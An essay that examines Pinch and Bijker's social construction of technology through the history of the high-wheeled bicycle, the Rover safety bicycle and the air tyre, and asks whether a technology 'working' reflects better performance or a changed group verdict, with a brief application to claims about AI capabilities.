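# Who settles when a technology works? Interpretive flexibility and closure, from the bicycle to AI

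## The claim that social groups settle whether a technology works

The social construction of technology, or SCOT, is a sociological approach to explaining what has changed when people say that a machine "finally works". Trevor Pinch, who had studied disputes in physics, and Wiebe Bijker, who had studied the history of technical objects, argued in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) that the form and success of a technology depend on the meanings that social groups give it. The everyday view, by contrast, is that the machine itself has changed because engineers removed its faults. On Pinch and Bijker's account, a dispute over a design ends when the groups that matter to it see their problems as solved, which need not be when the engineering is complete.

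The word "works" conflates three things. A standard is what a group demands of a machine. Performance is what the machine does, such as how fast it goes or how often it breaks. A verdict is the group's judgement that the machine works or does not. A verdict can change because the machine performs better. It can also change while the machine stays the same, because the group changes its demands or a new group arrives with different ones. Someone who hears only the verdict cannot tell which of these happened.

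### From scientific disputes to machines

The argument began with the study of science. In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor proposed a "strong programme" for studying scientific belief, and Pinch and Bijker took two demands from it. The sociologist should be impartial about whether a belief is true, and should explain true and false beliefs symmetrically, by the same kinds of cause. Their example compares X-rays, which exist, with N-rays, a radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903 and that other physicists soon decided did not exist. A historian who ignores symmetry explains the belief in X-rays by their existence and the belief in N-rays by wishful thinking or national pride. Bloor objected to explaining the two beliefs in different ways. The physicists of the time did not have the later verdict, so the historian should not use it to explain what they believed.

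Harry Collins and other sociologists built a research method on this rule, the Empirical Programme of Relativism (EPOR), which has three stages. First, they show the interpretive flexibility of a scientific finding, meaning that scientists can read it in more than one way. Second, they look for closure mechanisms, the social processes that limit this flexibility until scientists reach a consensus. Third, they relate those mechanisms to the wider society. By 1984 they had many studies of the first stage and were mostly working on the second, but nobody had completed the third for any contemporary science.

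EPOR researchers preferred to study live controversies because interpretive flexibility vanishes soon after scientists agree, and the printed record hardly preserves it. Interviews during a dispute bring out strong and conflicting opinions. Collins called the scientists most closely involved in a controversy the "core-set". The same scientists who dispute a result later share the consensus, so a sociologist can follow one group through the first two stages.

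Pinch and Bijker's scientific example, a dispute over the shape of the Sun, shows how the stages apply. In 1967 Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg, physicists at Princeton, reported that the Sun is flattened at its poles by about five parts in 100,000. Such a flattening would account for part of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's general relativity already explained without it. The measurement therefore counted against general relativity and in favour of a rival theory that Dicke had helped to devise. In the 1970s Henry Hill's group in Arizona found a much smaller flattening, and argued that extra brightness at the Sun's equator could mimic a bulge. Observations of the edge of the solar disc thus supported two conclusions, which is the flexibility of the first stage. Most physicists came to favour the rounder Sun. In the second stage the sociologist has to explain this agreement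 without appealing to the fact that the Sun is nearly round.

Pinch and Bijker proposed to study machines in the same way. They acknowledged that SCOT, the technological half of their programme, was the weaker half because it was still in its early empirical stages, while EPOR already had a body of research behind it. One precedent was David Noble's work on numerically controlled machine tools, in which he gave the same kind of account of a technology that succeeded and one that failed. Another was Michel Callon's work on the electric vehicle in France between 1960 and 1975. He found that almost everything in the controversy was negotiable, including which matters were technical and which were social.

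They argued against the linear history of technology, in which each design leads to the next and the present one was inevitable. In SCOT, development alternates between variation, when several designs compete, and selection, when some of them die out. A historian can always draw a straight line through the survivors afterwards, but the people choosing at the time saw several serious rivals, and other designs could have survived.

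### Groups, flexibility and closure

A relevant social group consists of people who share one meaning of an artefact, or made thing. It may be an army, a company, or people with no organisation at all. Users qualify, and so do some opponents. Pinch and Bijker included the "anti-cyclists" of Victorian England, who jeered and sometimes threw stones at riders, because the bicycle had a meaning for these opponents too. Pinch and Bijker also split groups where doing so helped to explain a design. They treated women cyclists of the 1880s as a separate group, but saw no likely gain in separating out the women who used fluorescent lamps.

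In his book *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995), Bijker recommended finding the groups by a snowball method. The researcher starts with a few participants or documents, notes every group they mention, follows those groups to further sources, and stops when no new ones appear. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, pointed out that this method can miss groups that others kept out of the design process. The participants may never mention such a group, leaving the researcher unaware that it is absent or why. Klein and Kleinman also compared the two histories of the bicycle that Bijker wrote or co-wrote. The 1984 version relies mainly on two groups of potential riders, while the 1995 version gives manufacturers a larger part and adds Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. Bijker advised researchers to use judgement about which groups to include,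 but Klein and Kleinman thought this inadequate for so serious a problem. They have a point, because a researcher who misses a group also misses its view of whether the technology works.

Applied to machines, interpretive flexibility means that different groups see different problems and merits in the same artefact, so its design and success are open to dispute. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a passage from *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, repeats the standard example of the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Women saw a machine that caught their skirts and threw them, while athletic young men saw a way to impress a lady. SCOT writers speak of two artefacts, the Unsafe machine and the Macho machine, although there was only one physical object.

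A sceptic could say this is only a difference of attitude. The sociologist Michael Mulkay had observed that it is easy to show that television means different things in different settings, but much harder to show that what counts as a "working television set" also depends on the setting. Pinch and Bijker replied that the disagreement over the bicycle had affected its design. The taste for speed led to larger front wheels, and the fear of falling led to lower wheels and saddles set further back. This answers Mulkay in part, because it shows that the groups' meanings influenced the design. But Mulkay had asked about what counts as working, and two groups can want different machines while agreeing entirely about what each machine does.

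Closure is the end of such a dispute, when the relevant groups see the problem as solved. Stabilization is the gradual process by which people come to take one form of an artefact for granted. Bijker (1990), in *Do not despair*, wrote that closure makes technical change proceed in steps, while the degree of stabilization rises and falls continuously between them. A design can also be more stabilized in one group than in another. Bijker traced stabilization through the wording of writers of the time. At first they had to specify that a bicycle had low wheels and a rear chain drive, but once the design had stabilized, the name "safety bicycle" was enough.

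Pinch and Bijker described two mechanisms of closure. Rhetorical closure happens when someone persuades people that a problem is solved, as the makers of the Facile bicycle tried to do with an advertisement. Closure by redefinition happens when people come to see an artefact as the solution to a different problem. The air tyre, for example, was meant to damp vibration but turned out to suit racing. Klein and Kleinman compare this to the programmers' joke that a bug is a feature, though the joke is looser than the definition because it requires only that the old problem stop bothering people. Through either mechanism, people can change their minds about whether a technology works without any change in its performance.

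Closure also affects what people remember. Bijker noted that when scientists reach consensus, they immediately rewrite the history of the controversy, with nature as the cause of their agreement. If people do the same with machines, those who say that a machine finally works will tend to credit the machine, whether or not it was what changed. Bijker also thought closure was almost irreversible. A cyclist with a puncture thinks about better air tyres or the repair kit left at home, not about going back to solid rubber.

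### Working as a result

Bijker later put the claim about working more strongly. In *Do not despair*, he wrote that he and Pinch had extended Bloor's rule by treating the working of a machine as the thing to explain. He described working as "the result of its being accepted in relevant social groups", not the cause of the machine's success. He kept this position in the 1995 book. In Klein and Kleinman's paraphrase, design stops because the relevant groups accept that the artefact works for them, not because it works in some objective sense.

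He uses the bicycle to argue that whether a machine works cannot explain its success or failure. The high-wheeler sold for a time because it worked very well for the men who rode it. A historian who says that it was dangerous and did not work, and was therefore bound to lose in the market, would have to call the same machine working to explain its earlier sales. The description would then change with the outcome it was meant to explain, so it would explain neither the sales nor the decline.

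Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp is less colourful but perhaps more persuasive. General Electric was considering two versions, one designed for efficiency and one for intensity of light. The electric utilities resisted, and the company gave in and agreed to make the intensity lamp. In Bijker's telling, managers designed that lamp at a business meeting, at a stage when economists would have said that design was over and the product was merely spreading. Two sets of companies bargained over which lamp to make, so "it worked" is a poor explanation of the choice.

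Bijker traced a group's standards to what he called its technological frame, meaning the goals, theories, model artefacts and test procedures that its members share. He distinguished situations by the number of frames involved. When no group dominates, as in the early years of the bicycle, many designs appear and some are radical. When one group dominates, it can insist on its own definition of the problem and of the proper solution. When two entrenched groups hold different frames, arguments that persuade one group do little to persuade the other, and the groups may appeal to third parties or look for a design that suits both, as the intensity lamp did. Because test procedures are part of the frame, a good test result may persuade only the people who already accept the test.

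Klein and Kleinman objected that Bijker repeatedly reports the success of a group or an artefact without specifying the factors behind it, and describes closure as consensus without explaining how the consensus forms. They argued that his account neglects power. His diagram of the bicycle places every group on the same footing around the artefact, but in practice some actors can defend a patent in court while others cannot get into the design process at all. Such matters belonged to the third stage of the original programme, which dealt with the wider society, but that stage played a minor part in the 1984 framework. Later researchers took up some of these questions. For example, Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) tied the continual redesign of mountain bikes to the flexible production systems that emerged in the mid-1970s.

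SCOT has a second gap besides the one that Klein and Kleinman found. If acceptance makes a machine work, and working cannot be used to explain acceptance, then something else must explain why the group accepted the machine. The obvious explanation is that it did what the group wanted. Whether SCOT can accept that answer depends on how one reads the claim.

### A weak and a strong reading

On the weak reading, groups choose the standard for whether a machine works, but whether the machine meets that standard does not depend on what they believe. On the strong reading, there is no fact about whether a machine works apart from the groups' verdict. The difference is clearest when persuasion alone changes a group's verdict, because the group can then be mistaken only on the weak reading.

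Bijker's writing gives some support to both readings. In *Do not despair*, he said that his relativism is a method and implies no ontological position, or view about what exists. The sociologist declines to use the working of a machine as an explanation. This is milder than the strong reading, which does take an ontological position. But saying that a machine works because it has been accepted is a causal claim, which goes further than leaving a question aside.

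The bicycle evidence fits the weak reading well. The pedals of a high-wheeler turned the front wheel directly, so at a given rate of pedalling, speed rose in proportion to the wheel's radius. Pinch and Bijker use this fact to explain why front wheels grew. Racing men chose speed as their standard, but the relation between radius and speed didn't depend on anyone's choice. Admirers and critics also largely agreed about the danger. One enthusiastic rider whom Pinch and Bijker quote granted that a large stone could send an unprepared rider over the handlebar, and that only fairly young and athletic men could ride the machine. People reached different verdicts because they judged the same performance by different standards.

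Bijker's 1990 essay opens with a harder case. On 16 October 1989 he and Pinch drove along Interstate 880 in Oakland, California, and hardly noticed the road. The next day an earthquake brought down its double-deck section, and the public learned that the concrete pillars contained vertical steel rods but no spiral reinforcement. Bijker told the story to show how a breakdown exposes the technical, political and economic parts of something everyone took for granted. The story also counts against the strong reading, because drivers accepted the road about as fully as people accept any technology, yet their acceptance did not make the pillars stronger. A defender could reply that the road did work by the drivers' standard until the earthquake, or that the consensus was never complete, since some engineers claimed they had known of the weakness but lacked the money to repair it. Both replies are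 reasonable, but they distinguish what people demanded of the road from what it could bear, as the weak reading does.

The strong reading does better where people dispute the performance itself. Dicke and Hill disagreed about what their measurements of the Sun meant, not about what they wanted from it. If groups choose the tests as well as the standards, and performance can be known only through tests, then standards and performance are hard to separate in practice. Still, the disagreement about the Sun's shape did not change its shape. The strong reading is also hard to apply to sociology itself. Critics had asked how researchers who deny scientific knowledge any special status can claim that status for their own findings, and Bijker admitted he had no satisfying answer.

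Symmetry alone does not decide between the readings, because a historian can follow it and still treat performance as a cause. Every design, successful or not, met some groups' standards and missed others'. The historian can describe all the designs in these terms, then ask whose judgment counted and why. Bijker's version is stricter because it never allows the working of the machine as a cause. The cases above do not seem to require that exclusion, but they do support the narrower rule that a historian who explains an outcome by saying a design "worked" must also say for whom and by what standard.

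People now make a claim about artificial intelligence that also depends on the word "work". According to this missing-piece claim, AI systems lack one capability, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training, and once developers add it, the systems will abruptly begin to work or become far more powerful. People who make this claim expect performance to jump, and they usually expect the verdict on whether the systems work to change at the same moment. Bicycles, missiles and earlier AI research provide cases for checking whether a sudden verdict came with a sudden gain in performance.

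## The high-wheeled bicycle and the safety bicycle, 1870 to 1898

Pinch and Bijker built their argument on the bicycle. The typical bicycle of the 1870s had a very large front wheel, a small rear wheel and pedals attached directly to the front hub. Cyclists later called it the "ordinary", to distinguish it from newer designs, and most people now call it the penny-farthing. People bought high-wheelers for more than a decade because a larger front wheel carried the rider farther with each turn of the pedals. By 1898 the usual bicycle had two low wheels and a chain that drove the rear one.

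### Why the front wheel grew

Each turn of the pedals moves a high-wheeler forward by the circumference of its front wheel. A wheel 54 inches (1.37 m) across covers about 4.3 m per turn, so a rider pedalling at 60 turns a minute travels at about 15.5 km/h. With a 36-inch wheel, the same pedalling rate gives about 10.3 km/h. Makers who wanted more speed at the same pedalling rate had to fit a larger wheel, and the length of the rider's legs limited its size.

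Gearing removes this limit because a chain can turn the driven wheel more than once for each turn of the pedals. The bicycle then travels π × D × r per turn of the pedals, where D is the diameter of the driven wheel and r is the number of times it turns. Cyclists describe gearing by the diameter of the directly driven wheel that would go equally far, so a 36-inch wheel that turns one and a half times is "geared to 54 inches". In 1879 Henry Lawson used a chain to drive the rear wheel of his Bicyclette, but he geared it to only 40 inches, or about 3.2 m per turn of the pedals. Its rider had to pedal at 81 turns a minute to keep up with a 54-inch high-wheeler pedalled at 60.

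A higher gear is not always faster, though, because each turn takes more force. The cycling historian Ritchie, in *Bicycle Racing and Recreation*, describes the high-wheeler as notoriously poor at climbing hills. Tricycles usually had lower gears, and fairly skilled bicyclists were astonished when tricyclists beat them uphill. Judged by speed, the best wheel was therefore the largest a rider could manage on a flat racing track, but might be a smaller one on a hilly road.

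The large wheel also made the bicycle dangerous. The rider sat high and almost directly above the point where the front wheel touched the ground. If a stone stopped the wheel, the rider and frame pitched forward over the wheel, a fall that cyclists called a "header". This happens roughly when the machine slows at a rate greater than g × b/h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height of the combined centre of mass of rider and machine, and b is how far that centre lies behind the point of contact. A bigger wheel raised h, and the forward saddle kept b small. Designers could reduce the danger by lowering the rider or moving the rider back, and most of the high-wheeler's rivals did at least one.

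### Two groups and many rivals

The same geometry made the high-wheeled bicycle the Macho machine to some people and the Unsafe machine to others. Pinch and Bijker quote a description of its riders as "young men of means and nerve", among them clerks, schoolmasters and dons, who rode mainly for sport. For the women and older riders who saw the Unsafe machine, some possible solutions required no change to the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker give the example of a change in attitudes to women wearing trousers.

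In the early 1880s the tricycle was the main choice for people who wanted to cycle but not on a high-wheeler. It made up a large part of the trade, and an 1886 catalogue listed 106 tricycles and 89 bicycles. A tricycle was stable, and a woman could ride one respectably in public, but it was heavy, hard to store and too expensive for most people. Some owners liked it partly because it was exclusive. Ritchie quotes an 1880 letter to the tricyclists of the Bicycle Touring Club whose writer called bicyclists "a disgrace to the pastime". Tricycles could also be fast. In 1885 T. R. Marriott rode one the length of Britain, from Land's End to John O'Groats, in 6 days and 15 hours, which beat the existing bicycle record by 45 minutes.

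Other designers kept to two wheels. The Xtraordinary still had a high front wheel but drove it with levers, which let the rider sit further back. The Facile also used levers but had a smaller front wheel, of 40 inches or slightly more. In the United States, the Star put the small wheel in front, which made the rider much less likely to be thrown over the front. The Kangaroo, which the Coventry firm of Hillman, Herbert and Cooper brought out in 1884, had a chain-driven front wheel of only 36 inches. Without gearing, a rider on a wheel that size would have had to pedal at about 130 turns a minute to average 22 km/h, roughly the pace of a long-distance road record at the time. The Kangaroo's gearing made the wheel equivalent to a 54-inch one, which reduced the rate to about 87 turns a minute.

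Lawson's Bicyclette was the closest of these machines to the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially. Its low gear put off riders who cared about speed, but that hardly explains why cautious riders did not buy it. Its looks may have put them off, since Pinch and Bijker describe it as ugly and "crocodile-like". The chain may also have been a problem. The Irish journalist R. J. Mecredy, whom Ritchie quotes, thought that chain-driven bicycles had been slow to catch on possibly because chains did not yet work well when people first proposed them. Another writer of the period said that manufacturers had learned from the tricycle how to make chain gearing properly, and that it had accustomed the public to the sight of a cyclist sitting low down, which people had previously mocked. Better gearing improved performance, whereas public acceptance of the low seat would have helped Lawson's machine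 even without any change to its parts.

### The Rover and its races

The successful machine was the Rover, which the Coventry firm of Starley and Sutton showed in London in February 1885. John Kemp Starley thought cyclists were wasting much of their power, especially on hills. He wanted to put the rider at the right distance from the ground, make the gearing variable, and place the saddle and handles so that the rider could press hardest on the pedals with the least fatigue. Because a chain drove the rear wheel, the rider could sit between the wheels, well behind the front one, and still go as far with each turn of the pedals as on a high-wheeler.

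The Rover entered the market during a craze for the Kangaroo. Hillman, Herbert and Cooper had started the craze with a 100-mile promotional road race in September 1884, and Starley and Sutton copied the method a year later. They offered a gold watch worth 50 guineas as first prize and kept the route secret to avoid crowds. Hillman, Herbert and Cooper answered with another race within a month. Defenders of amateur sport called such events a scandal, but the makers used the results in their advertisements. The average speeds are calculated from the times Ritchie gives.

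| Date | Machine | Rider | Time for 100 miles | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | High-wheeler | F. Appleyard | 7 h 15 min 18 s | 13.8 mph |
| September 1884 | Kangaroo | George Smith | 7 h 11 min 10 s | 13.9 mph |
| September 1885 | Rover | George Smith | 7 h 5 min 16 s | 14.1 mph |
| October 1885 | Kangaroo | Edward Hale | 6 h 39 min 5 s | 15.0 mph |

The Rover improved the record by less than 2 percent, and the Kangaroo then improved it by about 6 percent. These were not controlled tests, since wind and road conditions made a large difference and a maker could choose a favourable course. Smith is the only rider who appears twice, and after his ride on the Rover he said he was convinced it was the fastest machine ever made. Even so, the Kangaroo held the record when its sales collapsed. Its makers brought out a rear-driven machine in 1886, still insisting that no safety bicycle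 could equal the Kangaroo but conceding that customers wanted the rear-driven type.

Judging by these figures, speed over 100 miles does not explain why the Rover won, but its performance by other standards may. The Kangaroo's rider still sat over the front wheel, and Mecredy wrote in 1890 that the rear-driven type succeeded because it was fast and safe from headers. Starley and Sutton advertised the Rover as both the fastest and the safest machine ever made, a claim aimed at both the Macho and the Unsafe groups. Starley even considered dropping "Safety" from the name. The claim to be the fastest was doubtful after October 1885, but the Rover was fast enough that buyers no longer had to give up much speed to be safe. This fits the weak reading of SCOT, since the machine had to meet both groups' standards.

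The races both tested the bicycles and advertised them. The results were real, but the maker chose what to measure and paid for the publicity. A trade account from about 1887 credited the Rover's 100-mile race in particular with turning riders away from the Kangaroo. If that is right, the race helped to change the market permanently, even though its six-minute improvement stood for less than a month.

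### How long the change took

Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process. It begins in 1879 with Lawson's Bicyclette, when the relevant groups saw only an assortment of bicycles and tricycles. It ends in 1898, by which time the name "safety bicycle" had come to imply a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres as well as low wheels and a rear chain drive.

Figures in Ritchie suggest a much quicker change. At the London trade show of February 1887, two years after the Rover first appeared, makers exhibited 148 high-wheelers, 113 rear-driven safeties and 51 front-driven ones, including 22 Kangaroos. In 1888 the cycling writer Harry Hewitt Griffin estimated that the trade was making at least six safeties for every high-wheeler, and for some makers only one order in fifty was for a high-wheeler. The Rover type had taken most of the market in about three years.

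Both periods are defensible because they measure different things. The three years cover a change in what the trade made and sold, while the nineteen cover the move to an agreed design, including the frame and tyres that the first Rovers lacked. Pinch and Bijker's figure also depends on starting with Lawson, whose machine hardly sold. Anyone who says that a technology suddenly began to work has made a similar choice of dates. Someone judging the rear-driven bicycle by its sales could have said that it suddenly began to work in about 1886, when the layout was already seven years old.

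Different groups also changed their verdict at different times. Henry Sturmey, who edited the leading handbooks, acknowledged in 1887 that the rear-driven safety was now the most popular type, but he refused to believe that the high-wheeler would soon disappear. He wrote that it was still the most delightful kind of cycle for the young and active. In the summer of 1886, professional high-wheel racers in the south of France objected to a Belgian who entered their races on a rear-driven safety, and several times they refused to compete against it. They argued, fairly, that mixing tall and low machines on one track was dangerous, but they had also invested a good deal of money and skill in the high-wheeler. The French cycling union then ruled that the two types should race separately. According to Ritchie, this kept the high-wheeler in competition for about three more years.

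American manufacturers resisted the safety bicycle until their customers began buying it. Guroff (2018), in *The Mechanical Horse*, reports that Albert Pope, the leading American maker, toured the English factories for two months in 1886 and found nothing that was "in any way an improvement over our own". Imported safeties went on sale in the spring of 1887 to eager buyers, and Pope and his competitors rushed to produce their own. Safeties had also improved since his tour, and the trade account of about 1887 put the newest ones nearly 100 yards in a mile ahead of the previous year's, a gain of about 6 percent. But Pope had already seen the main English designs and dismissed them, so the sales probably did more than the extra speed to change his mind.

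The geographer Norcliffe, in *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry*, doubts that closure of this kind is ever general. He argues that a bicycle still means quite different things in China and the United States, and that such differences may last forever. This is a good objection to the idea that everyone ends up with one interpretation of an artefact. It is a weaker objection to the idea of stabilization, because people can agree about the form of a machine while using it for different purposes, as a commuter and a racing cyclist do when both expect a chain to the rear wheel.

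### The Facile advertisement

An advertisement for the Facile bicycle asked cyclists, "Why risk your limbs and lives on high Machines", when for road work a Facile of 40 or 42 inches gave all the advantages of a taller bicycle together with "almost absolute safety". Pinch and Bijker use it to illustrate rhetorical closure, which they see here as an attempt to end the controversy over the high-wheeler's safety by declaring the Facile perfectly safe. They call the claim rhetorical because engineers knew that the Facile's height and its rider's forward position were still hazardous.

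They are probably right that the advertisement exaggerated. But it warned readers that high machines could kill them and offered a lower machine with a different drive as the remedy, rather than declaring the high-wheeler safe. However inflated, this was an appeal to a difference in design. Readers who stopped believing that high-wheelers were dangerous would have had less reason to buy a Facile.

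In May 1884 J. H. Adams rode a 46-inch Facile from Land's End to John O'Groats in just under seven days, more than two days faster than the previous record, and Ritchie reports that the company used the ride in its publicity. The advertisement was about road riding, and Adams's rides gave some support to its claim of "all the advantages" there. The claim was exaggerated if it included top speed on a track, because an ungeared 42-inch wheel covers only about 3.35 m a turn.

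The more serious difficulty is that no closure followed, and Pinch and Bijker themselves write only of an attempt at it. Klein and Kleinman describe rhetorical closure as a declaration that no further problem exists, but by that definition any advertiser could achieve closure by printing one. Closure depends on what the relevant groups think, and there is no sign that cyclists saw the problem as solved. Designers kept producing safer bicycles, and within a few years buyers had moved to the Kangaroo and then to the Rover.

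Their scientific example, the dispute over the Sun's shape, is better. Physicists cited Hill's measurement whenever someone revived the question, without exploring possible loopholes in his experiment, and the controversy faded. Nothing comparable happened with the Facile. The advertisement shows that a maker tried to use words to dismiss a safety problem, but not that words alone have ever made a group decide that a machine works.

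### Parts that existed early

Bijker found it puzzling that the safety bicycle arrived so late, because the parts it needed had existed long before. As an early example, he cited a sketch among Leonardo da Vinci's papers of a two-wheeled vehicle with pedals and a chain. If people had had the parts for centuries, a new part could not explain why the safety bicycle succeeded in the 1880s. The explanation would have to lie with the groups who did or did not want such a machine.

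The drawing cannot support this argument. *Cycling through Time* (2004), an online exhibit by the IMSS science museum in Florence, states that Leonardo did not draw it. The sketch is on the back of a sheet in the Codex Atlanticus, a collection of his papers, and it became controversial in the 1970s, when restorers finished their work on the collection. The museum left open whether a pupil had drawn it or someone had forged it recently, but reported that most experts were strongly sceptical. A later review of cycling histories, *Bicycle Histories, they have a past, but do they have a future?* (2016), calls the claim for Leonardo "proven fraudulent" and credits the historian Hans-Erhard Lessing with refuting it.

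The same review rejects several other supposed forerunners. The story of the Comte de Sivrac's early machine is a fabrication, and no convincing evidence supports the bicycle that popular histories attribute to the Scotsman Kirkpatrick Macmillan. A chain-driven safety bicycle supposedly built by Eugène Meyer in 1870 came to light only in 1908 and is probably a fake. Without these machines, Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 is the first chain-driven bicycle of any importance. This shortens the delay that needs explaining from almost four centuries to the six years between the Bicyclette and the Rover.

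Much of the remaining puzzle comes from treating a part as available as soon as some version of it exists. A chain that stretches or breaks, for example, will not carry a rider 100 miles. Ritchie traces the Rover's components to two earlier trades. Makers of high-wheelers had developed light metal wheels and ball bearings, and makers of tricycles then improved the strength and flexibility of chains in the early 1880s. On this account, the high-wheeler was more than a detour on the way to the safety bicycle, because its makers developed parts that the safety needed.

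A clever mechanic could have built a single chain-driven bicycle earlier, but selling thousands of reliable ones also required good parts in large quantities. Norcliffe describes how Coventry entered the trade through a sewing-machine company that began making velocipedes, the bicycle's forerunners, in 1869. By about 1880 the leading Coventry firms had large factories with special machinery and an elaborate division of labour. Singer & Co. had separate departments for forging, wheel-making and brazing, among others, and nearly 200 people in its fitting shop alone. In the busy months Coventry sent out over 2,500 machines a month.

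An American customer had much the same idea as Starley at about the same time. The Public Domain Review's *Cycling Art* describes how Robert Scott, a wealthy manufacturer of fruit-paring devices, travelled to Coventry to commission a bicycle with a rear chain drive and wheels of equal size. He was frustrated to find that his design almost exactly matched the newly unveiled Rover. One coincidence is weak evidence, but it suggests that by the mid-1880s anyone who knew what Coventry could make could have thought of the design.

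This history gives some support to a missing-piece explanation, because the safety bicycle seems to have needed a good chain to work. But a good chain was not sufficient, since the Kangaroo had a good enough one in 1884 and disappeared within a few years. Makers also improved chains on tricycles over several years, rather than adding a missing part all at once. The Rover combined the better chain with a safer position for the rider, and it reached a public that had become used to low machines. Bijker was right that the mere existence of a part explains little, but in posing his puzzle he understates how much the parts improved.

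Most road improvements came too late to explain the safety bicycle's success. *Revolutions that freed the masses*, an article from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, dates tarmac and concrete on urban roads to the end of the nineteenth century and notes that cyclists led the campaigns for better surfaces. The American Good Roads Movement began its magazine in 1892, when the safety bicycle had already won. If anything, rough roads put the new design at a disadvantage, since a small wheel drops further into a hole than a large one. Sturmey had praised the Rover in 1885 for sparing its rider vibration, but cyclists found that on bad surfaces it shook them more than the high-wheeler had. According to Ritchie, this was their most common complaint, and it led makers to look for a softer tyre.

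## The air tyre, from vibration damper to racing tyre

In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop, a Scottish-born veterinary surgeon in Belfast who did not cycle, put air-filled tubes on the wheels of his young son's tricycle and patented the idea. Five years later, 85 percent of the tyres at the Stanley Show, London's annual cycle exhibition, were air tyres. Pinch and Bijker chose the air tyre as their example of closure by redefinition, because racing cyclists who did not care about a smoother ride adopted it to go faster.

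### Thomson's tyre and Dunlop's

Robert William Thomson, a Scottish engineer, invented an air tyre before Dunlop did. He patented it for carriages in 1845, when he was 23. Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre* describes a tube of rubberised canvas inside a leather casing that bolted to the wheel. Thomson demonstrated his "aerial wheels" in Regent's Park in London in March 1847, and one set ran for 1,200 miles without signs of wear. But he could not get rubber that was both thin and strong enough for the tubes, and he eventually turned to solid tyres. According to an article in Country Life, the air tyres were also expensive and few people wanted them.

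Thomson's patent claimed that air tyres would make a carriage quieter and smoother and reduce the power needed to draw it. A carriage that needs less power can go faster with the same horse, so people could have connected air tyres with speed more than forty years before anyone raced on them. Carriage owners may have cared less about this than cyclists did, since the horse did the work.

Dunlop reinvented the tyre without contact with the bicycle industry. Ritchie finds this surprising, since one might have expected the makers of solid tyres to try the idea first. Two Belfast bicycle makers, R. W. Edlin and Finlay Sinclair, built experimental machines for him. According to EBSCO's *Dunlop Patents the Pneumatic Tire*, the tyres survived 3,000 miles of test cycling. The tyres were too wide for existing frames, so Dunlop and Edlin ordered larger castings early in 1889 and used them for a first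 batch of twelve bicycles and six tricycles. About a year later Dunlop learned that his patent was invalid because Thomson's had come first.

### What people saw in the tyre

In Pinch and Bijker's account, Dunlop and his supporters saw the air tyre as a solution to vibration. Pinch and Bijker count three groups against it. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity in theory and in practice. The public thought it looked ridiculous, and in one description messenger boys "guffawed at the sausage tyre". Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not regard vibration as a problem. Only people who rode low-wheeled bicycles, or might want to, had any use for a solution.

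The size of a high-wheeler's front wheel partly explains why its riders were indifferent. When a rigid wheel of radius R hits a stone of height h, it has to pivot over the stone. The axle abruptly changes direction, and the machine loses the part of its motion that was directed at the stone. For any mass fixed rigidly to the wheel, the fraction of kinetic energy lost is 1 − (1 − h/R)², or about 2h/R when the stone is small. At a stone 5 mm high, a 54-inch wheel would lose about 1.5 percent of its energy and a 30-inch wheel about 2.6 percent. These are upper limits, because a rider's body bends and each wheel carries only part of the weight. But the small wheel still loses almost twice as much energy at each stone and shakes the rider harder.

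An air tyre reduces the jolt by letting the stone sink into it. The extra upward force is roughly the air pressure multiplied by the area of the stone. At 2 atmospheres above the surrounding air pressure, a stone with an area of one square centimetre pushes up with a force of about 20 newtons, the weight of 2 kg. The real force is somewhat greater because the tyre's casing is stiff. If the wheel is carrying 40 kg, this is still far too little to lift it, so the axle stays almost level. A solid tyre deforms only a little, so the stone lifts the wheel.

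The air tyre can also save energy on a fairly smooth surface. Rubber turns some energy into heat each time it compresses and springs back, whereas compressed air returns nearly all the energy. The advantage depends on thin walls, since a thick casing wastes energy as it flexes. An early rider in the United States complained that a heavy type of air tyre ran as if it were full of water.

The energy that shakes a cyclist comes from the bicycle's forward motion, so discomfort and lost speed are largely effects of the same jolts. This weakens the contrast between a tyre for comfort and a tyre for speed. Racing cyclists who dismissed vibration as a question of comfort had not recognised that it was also a problem by their own standard, speed.

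### The first races

William Hume, captain of a Belfast cycling club, was one of the first buyers of an air-tyred bicycle. His race results in 1889 and those of his rival Arthur du Cros are the earliest evidence of how the air tyre performed against other tyres. The table is based on Ritchie.

| Date | Meeting | On air tyres | Known opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Queen's College, Belfast | Hume | Three du Cros brothers on solid-tyred high-wheelers | Hume won all four of his races |
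| 1 June | Five-mile Championship of Ireland | Hume | Arthur du Cros on a solid-tyred safety | Du Cros won and Hume came second |
| 20 July | Liverpool Police Sports | Hume | Handicap fields | Hume won the one-mile and three-mile races |
| 5 September | Cork | Arthur du Cros | Unnamed | Du Cros won all four of his races |

Hume's spectacular victory in Belfast did not isolate the effect of the tyre. He rode a safety bicycle weighing only 23 pounds, while the du Cros brothers he beat rode high-wheelers, so the wheels and riding position differed as well as the tyres. In June he lost to a good rider on a solid-tyred safety.

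One defeat is weak evidence against the air tyre, and du Cros may simply have been the stronger cyclist. EBSCO describes Hume as only a fair racer who beat much better ones at Belfast. Du Cros's next choice is more informative, because after beating the air tyre on a solid one, he borrowed an air-tyred bicycle from Dunlop and won on it at Cork. His father, Harvey du Cros, had watched his other sons lose at Belfast, and by the end of November he was chairman of the company that sold Dunlop's tyres.

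At Liverpool, a handicapper changed his opinion of the air tyre within a day. Handicappers estimate how fast each competitor will go and give the slower ones a head start so that the race is close. Hume recalled that when the handicapper first saw the bicycle, he said he would have given Hume a longer start if he had known about it. By the end of the day he no longer thought so. His opinion changed suddenly because he had seen how the bicycle performed in a race, and the machine itself had not been improved.

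The stories of laughter turning into applause come partly from people with a commercial interest in the tyre. Arthur du Cros described the scene at Belfast in a 1938 memoir, after a career in the tyre business, and Pinch and Bijker's version closely resembles his. But a spectator at Liverpool remembered the crowd there changing in much the same way, and afterwards so many people gathered to see Hume's machine in a shop window that the police had to move them on.

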